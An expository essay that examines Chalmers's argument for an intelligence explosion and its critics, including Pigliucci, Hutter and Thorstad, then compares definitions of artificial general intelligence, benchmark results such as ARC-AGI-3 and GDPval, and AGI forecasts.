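The thesis holds in every row, but "within decades" is false in the last one. Chalmers therefore also needs an assumption about speed, and he suggests that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

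Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis the most crucial assumption in his argument and admits that it may fail. If each gain were half the one before, the machines would level off, as in the series that always stays less than 22% above its starting point. McDermott, whose commentary was among the most sceptical, raised this objection. Chalmers answered that his argument specifies a minimum size for each step. This fixes the logic, but defining a minimum does not guarantee that machines will be able to reach it.

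A teacher in an audience at Berkeley suggested a parallel to Good's argument. If someone trained a superteacher, better than any existing teacher at every part of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, since training teachers is part of teaching. A "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would expect this. The pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve, and a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Good's supporters can reply that an engineer can redesign the whole machine, whereas a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has. That difference is real, but it does not show that the gains would stay proportionate.

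Chalmers wanted his critics to say which premise they rejected, and he thought he had partly succeeded. By his count, seven of the commentators were wholehearted sceptics, but only three of them engaged with the premises in detail. He was mildly disappointed that nobody had focused on the proportionality thesis.

### Pigliucci's charge

Chalmers gave talks on the argument before he published it. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard one at the City University of New York in 2009 and attacked it on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009). According to Pigliucci, Chalmers "consistently refused to define" AI, AI+ and AI++, gave no reasons for his premises, and relied on extrapolating the growth of computing power.

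None of this is true of the published article, in which Chalmers defines all three levels and argues for each premise. He also warns against extrapolating from hardware, because he thinks finding the right algorithms is a bigger obstacle.

What Chalmers said in New York is less certain. The philosopher Richard Brown, who was also there, wrote in *The Singularity, Again* on The Brains Blog that he could not recall whether Chalmers used the word "extrapolation" but was sure that Chalmers's argument did not depend on it. A reader of Pigliucci's post linked to a recording of a talk and wrote that Chalmers does define the levels in it. In the article, Chalmers thanks his audience at the university, so their questions may have led him to clarify the definitions.

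Pigliucci had a better point when he asked how anyone would measure intelligence well enough to tell AI+ from AI++. Suppose a mouse scores 1 on some scale and the most intelligent human scores 100. AI++ then begins at 199 if "as far beyond" means an equal difference, or at 10,000 if it means an equal ratio. If machines start at 100 and improve by 10% each generation, they need eight generations to reach 199 and 49 generations to reach 10,000. Chalmers doesn't say which meaning he intends, and no existing test could score a mouse and a physicist on the same scale. For most of the argument, he openly assumes that a suitable measure exists.

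Without a shared scale, people can also argue about different things. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord claimed that ordinary computers could never create AI++ because they cannot create a machine of a mathematically more powerful class. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein might all belong to the ordinary class, which would leave plenty of room in it for machines more intelligent than Einstein. Bringsjord's sense of "intelligent" was therefore quite different from Chalmers's everyday one.

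Superintelligence might not be a matter of degree. In *Satori Before Singularity*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan asks how much sense people can make of a mind whose organisation is better in kind than theirs. His example is an AI that does not share the human commitment to a division between subject and object. If the important difference is of this kind, it is unclear what "10% more intelligent" would mean.

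### Defeaters and whether the argument is testable

Pigliucci also complained that allowing defeaters reduces the argument to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". This would be fair if anything that prevents superintelligence counted as a defeater. Chalmers rules out that definition in the article because it would make his conclusion almost trivial. For him, a defeater can only stop people or machines from using an ability they have. If they lack the ability, one of his premises is false.

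Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, such as disasters and shortages, and motivational ones, in which people or machines do not want to go further or actively stop others from doing so. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees that a lack of desire to go further is the most likely reason for a singularity not to happen, though he does not think it very likely. When Chalmers discussed active prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try it, since a foreign power might then build AI+ first.

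Suppose that it is 2400 and there is no superintelligence. The verdict depends on the reason.

| What happened | Verdict on the argument |
|---|---|
| A nuclear war ended computer manufacturing in 2050 | Not tested |
| Governments banned the research and enforced the ban | Not tested |
| Well-funded researchers tried for centuries and never matched an average person | First premise false |
| Machines passed the best humans, but the gains then shrank to almost nothing | Third premise false |
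| Researchers could never get enough electricity | Unclear |

The argument is therefore testable in principle. The last row is unclear because a shortage makes it hard to tell an unused ability from a missing one. Chalmers says this matters little for his purposes, but it matters a lot for a test, because a supporter could blame any failure on a lack of money or energy.

Motives cause a similar problem. If an AI+ system doesn't build a successor, an observer may not be able to tell whether it couldn't or chose not to. Chalmers suggests that such systems might be intelligent enough to see that creating successors was against their interests. He may be right, but a supporter of his argument could give the same explanation for a machine that had tried and failed.

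Even a sound argument of this form doesn't show that superintelligence is likely. If the chance of superintelligence is 80% when there are no defeaters, and the chance of avoiding every defeater is 50%, the overall chance is only 40%. At a seminar that Brown describes, the philosopher Jesse Prinz claimed that human extinction was more likely than the singularity. Prinz and Chalmers could both be right, since extinction is a defeater.

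In his published commentary, Prinz wrote that Chalmers's argument "seems to prove too much". He reasoned that if superintelligence is inevitable, superintelligent beings have probably already created many simulated people, and we are probably among them. Chalmers reports that Prinz expected our creators to destroy us before we could threaten them with an AI++ of our own. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably leave most of their simulations to run unobserved and have little to fear from them. It is hard to see what evidence could settle this dispute, so Prinz's objection is a poor example of a testable defeater.

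A claim about an intelligence explosion can be more specific than Chalmers's. In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents judged an argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent put the chance that this argument was broadly correct at 41–60%, as in earlier rounds since 2016. The figures for speed and time make the claim clearer, but the question does not define a unit of technological progress, and the word "could" allows someone to accept the argument without expecting the acceleration to happen.

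### An explosion without intelligence

Some critics doubt that there is any single thing called intelligence. At the seminar, the philosopher Ned Block suggested that human intelligence might be a "bag of tricks" that would not explode. Chalmers therefore has a second version of the argument that does without the word. It needs two abilities:

- G is an ability that amplifies itself. People can create systems with more of it than they have, and more G always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
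- H is an ability that people care about and that rises with G. A large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, G will explode and H will explode with it. He suggests that G could be programming ability and H some specific kind of reasoning. This answers Pigliucci's complaint that G was unspecified, though Chalmers offers programming only as a plausible candidate.

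The conclusion about H does not quite follow. Chalmers requires only that for every level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it, and he sets no limit on how high that level of G may be.

Suppose that H rises by one unit each time G becomes ten times larger, so that H = log₁₀ G. If G grows by 10% a generation, H rises by log₁₀ 1.1, or about 0.04, every generation. H will eventually pass any level, as the loose link requires, but it grows only linearly. Starting from H = 1, a 100-fold increase would take about 2,400 generations. Chalmers gives an example, which also meets his condition, in which a 1,000-fold increase in G is enough for a 100-fold increase in H. That would take only 73 generations, so H explodes in his example but not in the logarithmic case.

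Chalmers loosens the link further in some cases. For instance, better designers might not be happier, but they might be better at creating happy systems. He also says the link has to hold only within some type of system, not in every possible machine. These changes make the argument more likely to be sound, but harder to refute. Even if a critic found no link in any existing machine, some other type of machine might still have one.

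The version with G and H is therefore unclear mainly in its claim that abilities rise together. This is still an improvement, because researchers can study particular pairs of abilities without first agreeing on what intelligence is. They could test, for example, whether AI systems that are better at programming are also better at designing drugs. But they would learn little about diplomacy from a result about drug design. Chalmers calls it an open question how strongly such abilities are linked.

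Someone also still has to decide how to measure ability, including what "10% better at programming" means. Chalmers admits that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore limits it to scales that fit people's intuitive sense of how intelligent a system is. Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be biased towards human abilities. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. This is a good reason to be interested in the result, but it does not settle which measure to use when people's intuitions differ.

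### Faster thinking and greater intelligence

Hutter, an AI researcher, largely agrees with Chalmers but thinks Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" a proper definition of intelligence. Without that definition, it is unclear what an intelligence explosion would look like, particularly how it would differ from a speed explosion, which is a rapid growth in computing resources.

Hutter imagines a society of digital minds living in a virtual world. If engineers made their computers 1,000 times faster, a mind that used to solve a puzzle in a week would solve it in about ten minutes. But it still couldn't solve a problem that it could never have solved at the old speed, however long it tried. If everything in the virtual world sped up equally, the minds would notice no change, because their clocks would run faster too.

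People outside the virtual society would notice its speed at first. They could record events and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Hutter thinks the society might eventually look like random noise to them, because data compressed as far as possible look random. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if nobody inside or outside observes it.

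Chalmers answered that the speedup probably would not be uniform, so the minds could compare themselves with slower processes. Better algorithms would also change the quality of their thinking. But he agreed that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. He suggested separating improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms and simply deciding which to count as intelligence.

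Chalmers himself was inconsistent about whether greater speed counts as greater intelligence. In 2010 he stipulated that an increase in speed alone does not. In 2012 he argued that even if algorithms were close to their limits, greater speed and numbers might produce something very close to AI++. His example was a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, which means working about 160 million times as fast. Under the 2010 rule, that speed would not make it more intelligent than the project's scientists.

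Both rules are reasonable, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same machine. A forecaster could avoid the dispute by saying how long the machine has to finish its task. The fast machine would far outperform any human team if the deadline were one day, but a large enough team might match it if there were no deadline.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024) examines the proportionality thesis more closely in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he gives five reasons to doubt the growth that would have to follow.

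He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and the claim that very rapid growth will continue over a very long range is extraordinary. Fast growth often slows down. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

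Some versions of the claim are more extraordinary than others. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad describes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows 1,000-fold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Chalmers allows decades. A 100-fold increase in thirty years requires growth of about 17% a year, which is a high rate to sustain for so long but much lower than Bostrom's model requires. A doubling every two years, or about 1,000-fold growth in twenty years, would be fast enough for Chalmers, though Thorstad says this is often too slow to count as an explosion.

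Thorstad also expects good ideas to become harder to find, as fish do in a pond after people have caught the easy ones. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. An AI doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder for anyone to find.

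His example of computer chips is less one-sided. The productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, but transistor counts kept doubling because companies spent far more on research. AI could similarly increase research effort, so progress could still accelerate unless productivity falls faster than effort grows.

Another of his reasons is bottlenecks, where the slow parts of a process hold back the rest. Hardware is an example, since companies need time to mine materials, build factories and generate power. This is a strong objection to an explosion within days, but a weaker one to Chalmers's timescale of decades, in which companies could build many factories.

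Physical limits will eventually stop growth. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and that chips overheat if too much energy passes through them. But the limits of current chips may be far from the limits of intelligence. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows at least human-level intelligence at that power. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the maximum intelligence that physics allows.

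Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which many people would find hard to believe.

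The evidence from chess and Go depends on how skill is measured. Players' ratings are logarithmic, since each 400-point lead over an opponent multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten. If a rating rises linearly, those odds grow exponentially. The rescaling problem therefore affects Thorstad as well as Chalmers, and neither can say how fast intelligence is growing until they agree on a scale. Thorstad could fairly reply that the burden of providing that scale is on those who predict an explosion.

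Thorstad's objection to Chalmers's evidence is more damaging. Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis by pointing out that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, separated designing a computer from designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that gains would stay proportionate through many generations of machines.

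Thorstad adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they could not have designed a computer. It is also unclear whether the difference in design ability between Turing and his contemporaries was small, or whether Turing's machines could design anything themselves. These criticisms leave the proportionality thesis with almost no direct support, though they do not show that it is false.

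Thorstad has changed his wording in the same direction. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in a working paper with the same title (Thorstad, 2022) and "undersupported" in the published version. The second word fits his evidence better. He still writes that it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false, which is more than his five reasons establish.

### Answers to Thorstad

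Some defenders of the singularity hypothesis have responded by claiming less. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version has better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. AI & Humanity Lab's *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

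Thorstad does not rule out such claims. He grants that falling research productivity may not be a severe problem for research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. He mainly objects to the claim that growth will continue until machines are as far above people in intelligence as people are above mice. Someone who predicts a few years of very fast progress can accept most of his objections, but is no longer defending Chalmers's conclusion that there will be AI++.

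Davidson and his co-author also defend the strong version, using a mathematical model and evidence about progress in machine learning. They assume by default that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective compute. A reader objected that copies of one AI would all have the same ideas and blind spots, so doubling their number would not double the useful work. The co-author replied with the example of Ava, a talented engineer whose copies could retrain and work on different problems, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. Both points seem right, but the first lowers the estimated value of extra copies and the second raises it, so the assumption needs testing.

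The evidence on returns to research is also uncertain. The same reader found a misprint in the 90% range for one of the paper's estimates. The corrected range, 0.82 to 2.42, includes both returns too low for progress to speed up by itself and returns high enough for it to do so.

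## Definitions of artificial general intelligence and claims that it has arrived

Good, Chalmers and Thorstad argued about what would happen after machines reached the human level. Some researchers say machines have already reached it. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models of the day were AGI, and in February 2026 four academics made a similar claim in *Nature*. Others look at the same test results and disagree, largely because they define AGI differently.

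*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. He used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularized the term among computer scientists, using it for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Their definition does not specify which tasks or which people.

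### What the main definitions count

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to the number of jobs or to what they are worth. In a hypothetical economy with 60 manual workers who earn $30,000 a year and 40 office workers who earn $80,000, an AI that outperformed people at every office job and no manual job would be better at only 40% of the jobs, but those jobs pay 64% of the wages. Manual work may not count at all. Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests the company did not have physical work in mind.

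OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also considered a much simpler standard, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. The standard could also exclude a generally intelligent AI if the company that built it gave it away and made no profit from it.

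Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted a definition that depends on what a system can do and not on whether anyone uses it. Simon drew the same line in 1960 between what machines could do and how people would use them. The Google DeepMind researchers leave out physical tasks but include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They then rank general systems by how well they do on most tasks:

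| Level | Minimum performance on most tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person |

The percentiles compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill. Most adults cannot program, so a system that programs better than the average adult might still be far below level 2, which requires matching the median programmer.

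In September 2023 Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1. They thought level 2 best matched what most people mean by AGI, but placed the definition in OpenAI's charter at level 4. That definition requires less than level 4, because it uses the phrase "outperform humans" without specifying which humans. A system slightly better than the typical worker in each job would meet it as written.

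The word "most" causes the same difficulty in the levels as it does in the charter. A system at the 89th percentile on every task is only Competent, while one at the 90th percentile on just over half of them and very poor at the rest could count as Expert. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a related criticism by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the scale treats a system as either narrow or general. Their own scale, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has several degrees of generality, one of which covers a majority of human cognitive domains. Morris and colleagues also admit that nobody can place a system on their scale unambiguously without a standard set of tasks, which they did not provide.

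### A test of ten abilities

Hendrycks and 32 co-authors proposed a set of tasks. They define AGI as an AI with mental abilities at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of studies of how people's test scores correlate. The theory also covers smell, touch and movement, but they used only ten mental abilities, each worth 10% of the score, and they count a system that scores 100% as AGI.

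| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

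Some of the tasks GPT-5 failed are easy for people. To test memory storage, an examiner might ask for the name of someone the system met yesterday or a shopping list from earlier in the day. One speed test is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds.

The total depends on weighting the abilities equally. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. It would score 74% if those three abilities made up 60% of the total, and about 49% if they made up 15%. Hendrycks and colleagues say other weights could be reasonable. They recommend publishing the full profile of scores, because a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to remember anything new.

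Hendrycks and colleagues also refuse to give credit for "capability contortions", in which a system uses one ability to make up for the lack of another. For example, a programmer can paste an entire project into a model's working memory every morning because the model has forgotten the previous day's work. Hendrycks and colleagues think this hides a weakness, since it is expensive and breaks down on tasks that take weeks. Morris and colleagues hold that a definition should cover what a system accomplishes, not how, so a workaround that does the job should count. An employer would probably accept such a workaround for short tasks but not for long ones.

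A system can score below 100% and still be as able as a typical graduate, because full marks represent someone highly proficient at everything on the list, and many people with degrees would fall short in mathematics or memory. The published tables include no human scores for comparison. The grading also leaves room for judgement, because the definition describes tasks without fixing a set of questions, and anyone may grade a system. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for companies to train their models on the answers, but it also means that two careful graders could reach different totals.

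### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, therefore defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. It tests for this with puzzles unlike anything in a model's training. The newest set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of them.

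In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for it on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories, using features OpenAI had designed.

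The two famous scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize published the full set:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest reasoning setting, far above its best result without it. The software therefore improved the score more than extra reasoning did. This shows why a forecast first has to specify which system it covers and what help that system gets.

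There is a good argument for each harness. People remember more between moves than what they write down, so the adapter arguably gives Astra a memory closer to a human player's. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and only a common harness allows a fair comparison between companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many outlets, including TNW itself, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still an enormous improvement.

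Astra also learned the games quickly. With the adapter, at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could solve the games, and it acknowledges that they did not. People are still far cheaper. ARC Prize paid them about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the $18,817 it cost to run Astra for the 99.9% score would have paid for more than 1,400 attempts.

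OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His claim was limited to the benchmark. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". This seems right by ARC Prize's own definition, since learning small games as efficiently as people do is much less than learning any human skill that efficiently.

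### Tests on paid work

Simon's forecast of 1960 was about work, and two tests from autumn 2025 come closer to it than any puzzle.

For OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had experienced professionals in 44 occupations write tasks from their own jobs, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing. The tasks took a person about seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same field then compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with work rated at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5.

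In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. The average project had taken about 29 hours and cost more than $600. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%), and an agent using GPT-5 succeeded on four.

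So GPT-5 did acceptable work on 39% of the *GDPval* tasks but on less than 2% of the freelance projects. The freelance projects were longer, and many involved video, sound or three-dimensional models, which GPT-5 handled poorly. The *GDPval* tasks came with complete instructions and the necessary files, but working out what a client wants is often a large part of a job. Neither sample represents all desk work or includes physical work.

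These scores are now a year old, which is a long time in this field. By December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% on *GDPval* for its next major model, GPT-5.2. That score suggests that AI can match professionals on many self-contained desk tasks, but it would not have met Simon's standard of "any work", which includes manual jobs.

AI that can do part of a job also does not necessarily increase the amount of finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied software developers and found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At the top of that range, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before. Testing and deciding what to build may have become the slow steps, or developers may be using AI to write code that hardly anyone needs. Either would explain how a machine could be very good at a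 task without doing much for the economy.

### The claim in *Nature* and the replies

The strongest academic statement that human-level AI exists is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are now generally intelligent.

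They do not rely on a single test. As Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains, they describe three levels of evidence:

1. Basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in a Turing test.
2. Gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They think the best language models have reached the first two levels. They consider the third unnecessary, since very few people reach it and nobody denies that the rest are intelligent. They also argue that a system can be generally intelligent without resembling a person.

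Chen and colleagues are most persuasive when they argue from fairness. People credit one another with general intelligence on the basis of conversation and achievements, and it would be odd to demand more of a machine just because it is a machine. But, as Chalmers warned, abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. Someone who wins a mathematics medal can almost certainly remember what happened yesterday, whereas GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and nothing for storing memories. Chen and colleagues can correctly reply that people with severe amnesia are still intelligent, but few employers would hire them for most kinds of work.

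Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Nature*. A longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that claims that AGI has arrived confuse high scores on benchmarks, which companies can often game, with the real-world flexibility that AGI has always meant. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Marcus, also warn that companies train models on material very like the tests. This objection was weaker in September 2026 than in February, because Astra had done well on games that ARC Prize designed to be unfamiliar. It still applies to flexibility outside games. In 2022 Marcus proposed five tasks for AGI, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Chen and colleagues would not require that, since it needs a body.

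The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) makes a different objection in a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*. He argues that nobody fully knows how the human mind works, so intelligence is the only explanation available for what people do. But engineers built language models to predict the next piece of text, and he argues that this known mechanism explains the models' behaviour without reference to intelligence. To establish AGI, he would want behaviour that the mechanism cannot fully explain.

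Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but no computer program could meet his standard, whatever it achieved, because its code always accounts for its output. By the same standard, people would apparently stop being intelligent once neuroscientists had finished explaining the brain. Researchers also have to test a model to find out which problems it can solve, because knowing that it predicts text is not enough to work this out. Like Searle's argument, Vannacci's is more about whether a machine has a mind than about what it can do.

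The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the simpler objection that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". People and perhaps animals have general intelligence to different degrees, but readers take "AGI" to mean an event after which machines can replace most office workers. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) avoids this slip by dividing AGI into three grades. Weak AGI requires only average human performance, while full AGI requires a system that works alone at expert level on roughly all intellectual tasks and learns efficiently. The evidence in *Nature* supports a claim of weak AGI much better than a claim of full AGI.

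### Does GPT-6 Astra qualify?

Astra came out seven months after the comment in *Nature*, so its authors were judging weaker models. The available evidence leads to different verdicts on Astra under different definitions:

| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | They already counted weaker models |
| Morris and colleagues, level 2 | Arguable | AI matches professionals on many desk tasks, but there is no standard set to show that this is true of most |
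| OpenAI's charter | Not shown | No test covers most paid work done with little supervision |
| ARC Prize | Not shown | Its efficiency at learning is proven only for small games |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not shown, and no if it still cannot store lasting memories | A zero for one ability limits the total to 90% |

More test results would settle some of these questions. For instance, a researcher could test Astra on the ten abilities in a few weeks. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still takes its scores from the 2025 table, which covers only GPT-4 and GPT-5. But no result would make Chen and colleagues agree with Hendrycks and colleagues, because they disagree about what counts as general intelligence, not about what the systems can do. Chen and colleagues consider a machine that reasons superbly but cannot form memories to be a general intelligence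 with a disability, while Hendrycks and colleagues do not yet consider it a general intelligence.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as level 2 and says that current systems are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. It adds that, because of this unevenness, the first system to qualify will already be superhuman at many tasks. A machine that resembles an average person all round will therefore probably never exist.

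### Why forecast dates are so far apart

Forecasts of AGI made in 2026 range over more than twenty years:

| Source | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
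| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. The Metaculus forecasts here are from July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute published its results in June 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people whose forecasts on other questions have been unusually accurate.

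Different definitions account for most of the four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates. About 1,800 people answered the first question and 1,900 the second, and many probably answered both. The weaker question is about four specific feats, such as doing well on a school mathematics test and learning an old video game. The stronger one adds a two-hour Turing test and requires the system to assemble a complicated model car.

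The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters the same question, and the two groups' dates were only three years apart, so who answered made little difference.

The gap between 2032 and 2050 is harder to explain because both the definition and the forecasters differ. The definition probably explains much of the gap, since passing a few tests and assembling a model car is a much lower standard than beating nine out of ten professionals in every desk occupation. People who choose to forecast AI on a website may also be more optimistic than a panel recruited by an institute.

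The condition "if before 2100" makes the later dates look earlier than they are. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance of AGI by 2100. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until later. This calculation is approximate because it combines two medians from a panel, but the direction of the effect is clear.

Wording alone can have an even larger effect. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that the 2023 survey of AI researchers gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The two questions meant nearly the same thing and the respondents were from the same population, yet the answers were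 69 years apart. That is a reason to distrust both dates and any comparison of AGI forecasts that ignores the exact question.

### Can the term be repaired?

Aguilera Briones thinks that more evidence will not settle what AGI means. He compares it to terms in politics and art that both describe and praise something, so people keep disputing them even when they agree on the facts. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against six positions using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim met only the definitions based on task performance, and failed under Google DeepMind's levels, the ten abilities and Chollet's definition. He could not judge it by the economic definitions without data on whether AI was replacing workers, and the sixth position rejects yes-or-no verdicts. He did all the scoring himself,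 and says that others need to repeat it.

He is also concerned about who chooses the definition. A company that can declare AGI can affect its own share price, its contracts and the rules that apply to it, so he wants public bodies to be able to check and revise the definition. This matters even if there is a good scientific definition, because it would still not be safe to let companies judge whether their own systems meet it.

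Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues mathematically that nobody can call a system AGI without also specifying the tasks, how often each occurs, the measure of success and the resources allowed. His basic quantity is an average:

G = the expected performance of a system on tasks drawn from a given mix, within a given budget

Suppose a system succeeds on 95% of routine tasks and 25% of unfamiliar ones, and the standard for AGI is 80% overall. The system passes with 88% if nine in ten tasks are routine, but fails with 67% if only six in ten are. The result depends on the mix of tasks, which Simon left open when he wrote "any work".

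Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as AGI. If 1% of the tasks change, the average score can fall by at most one percentage point, so only a system close to the threshold would stop qualifying. The result is more worrying if "small" means slightly rewording every task, because a system might then fail many of them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions for this reason.

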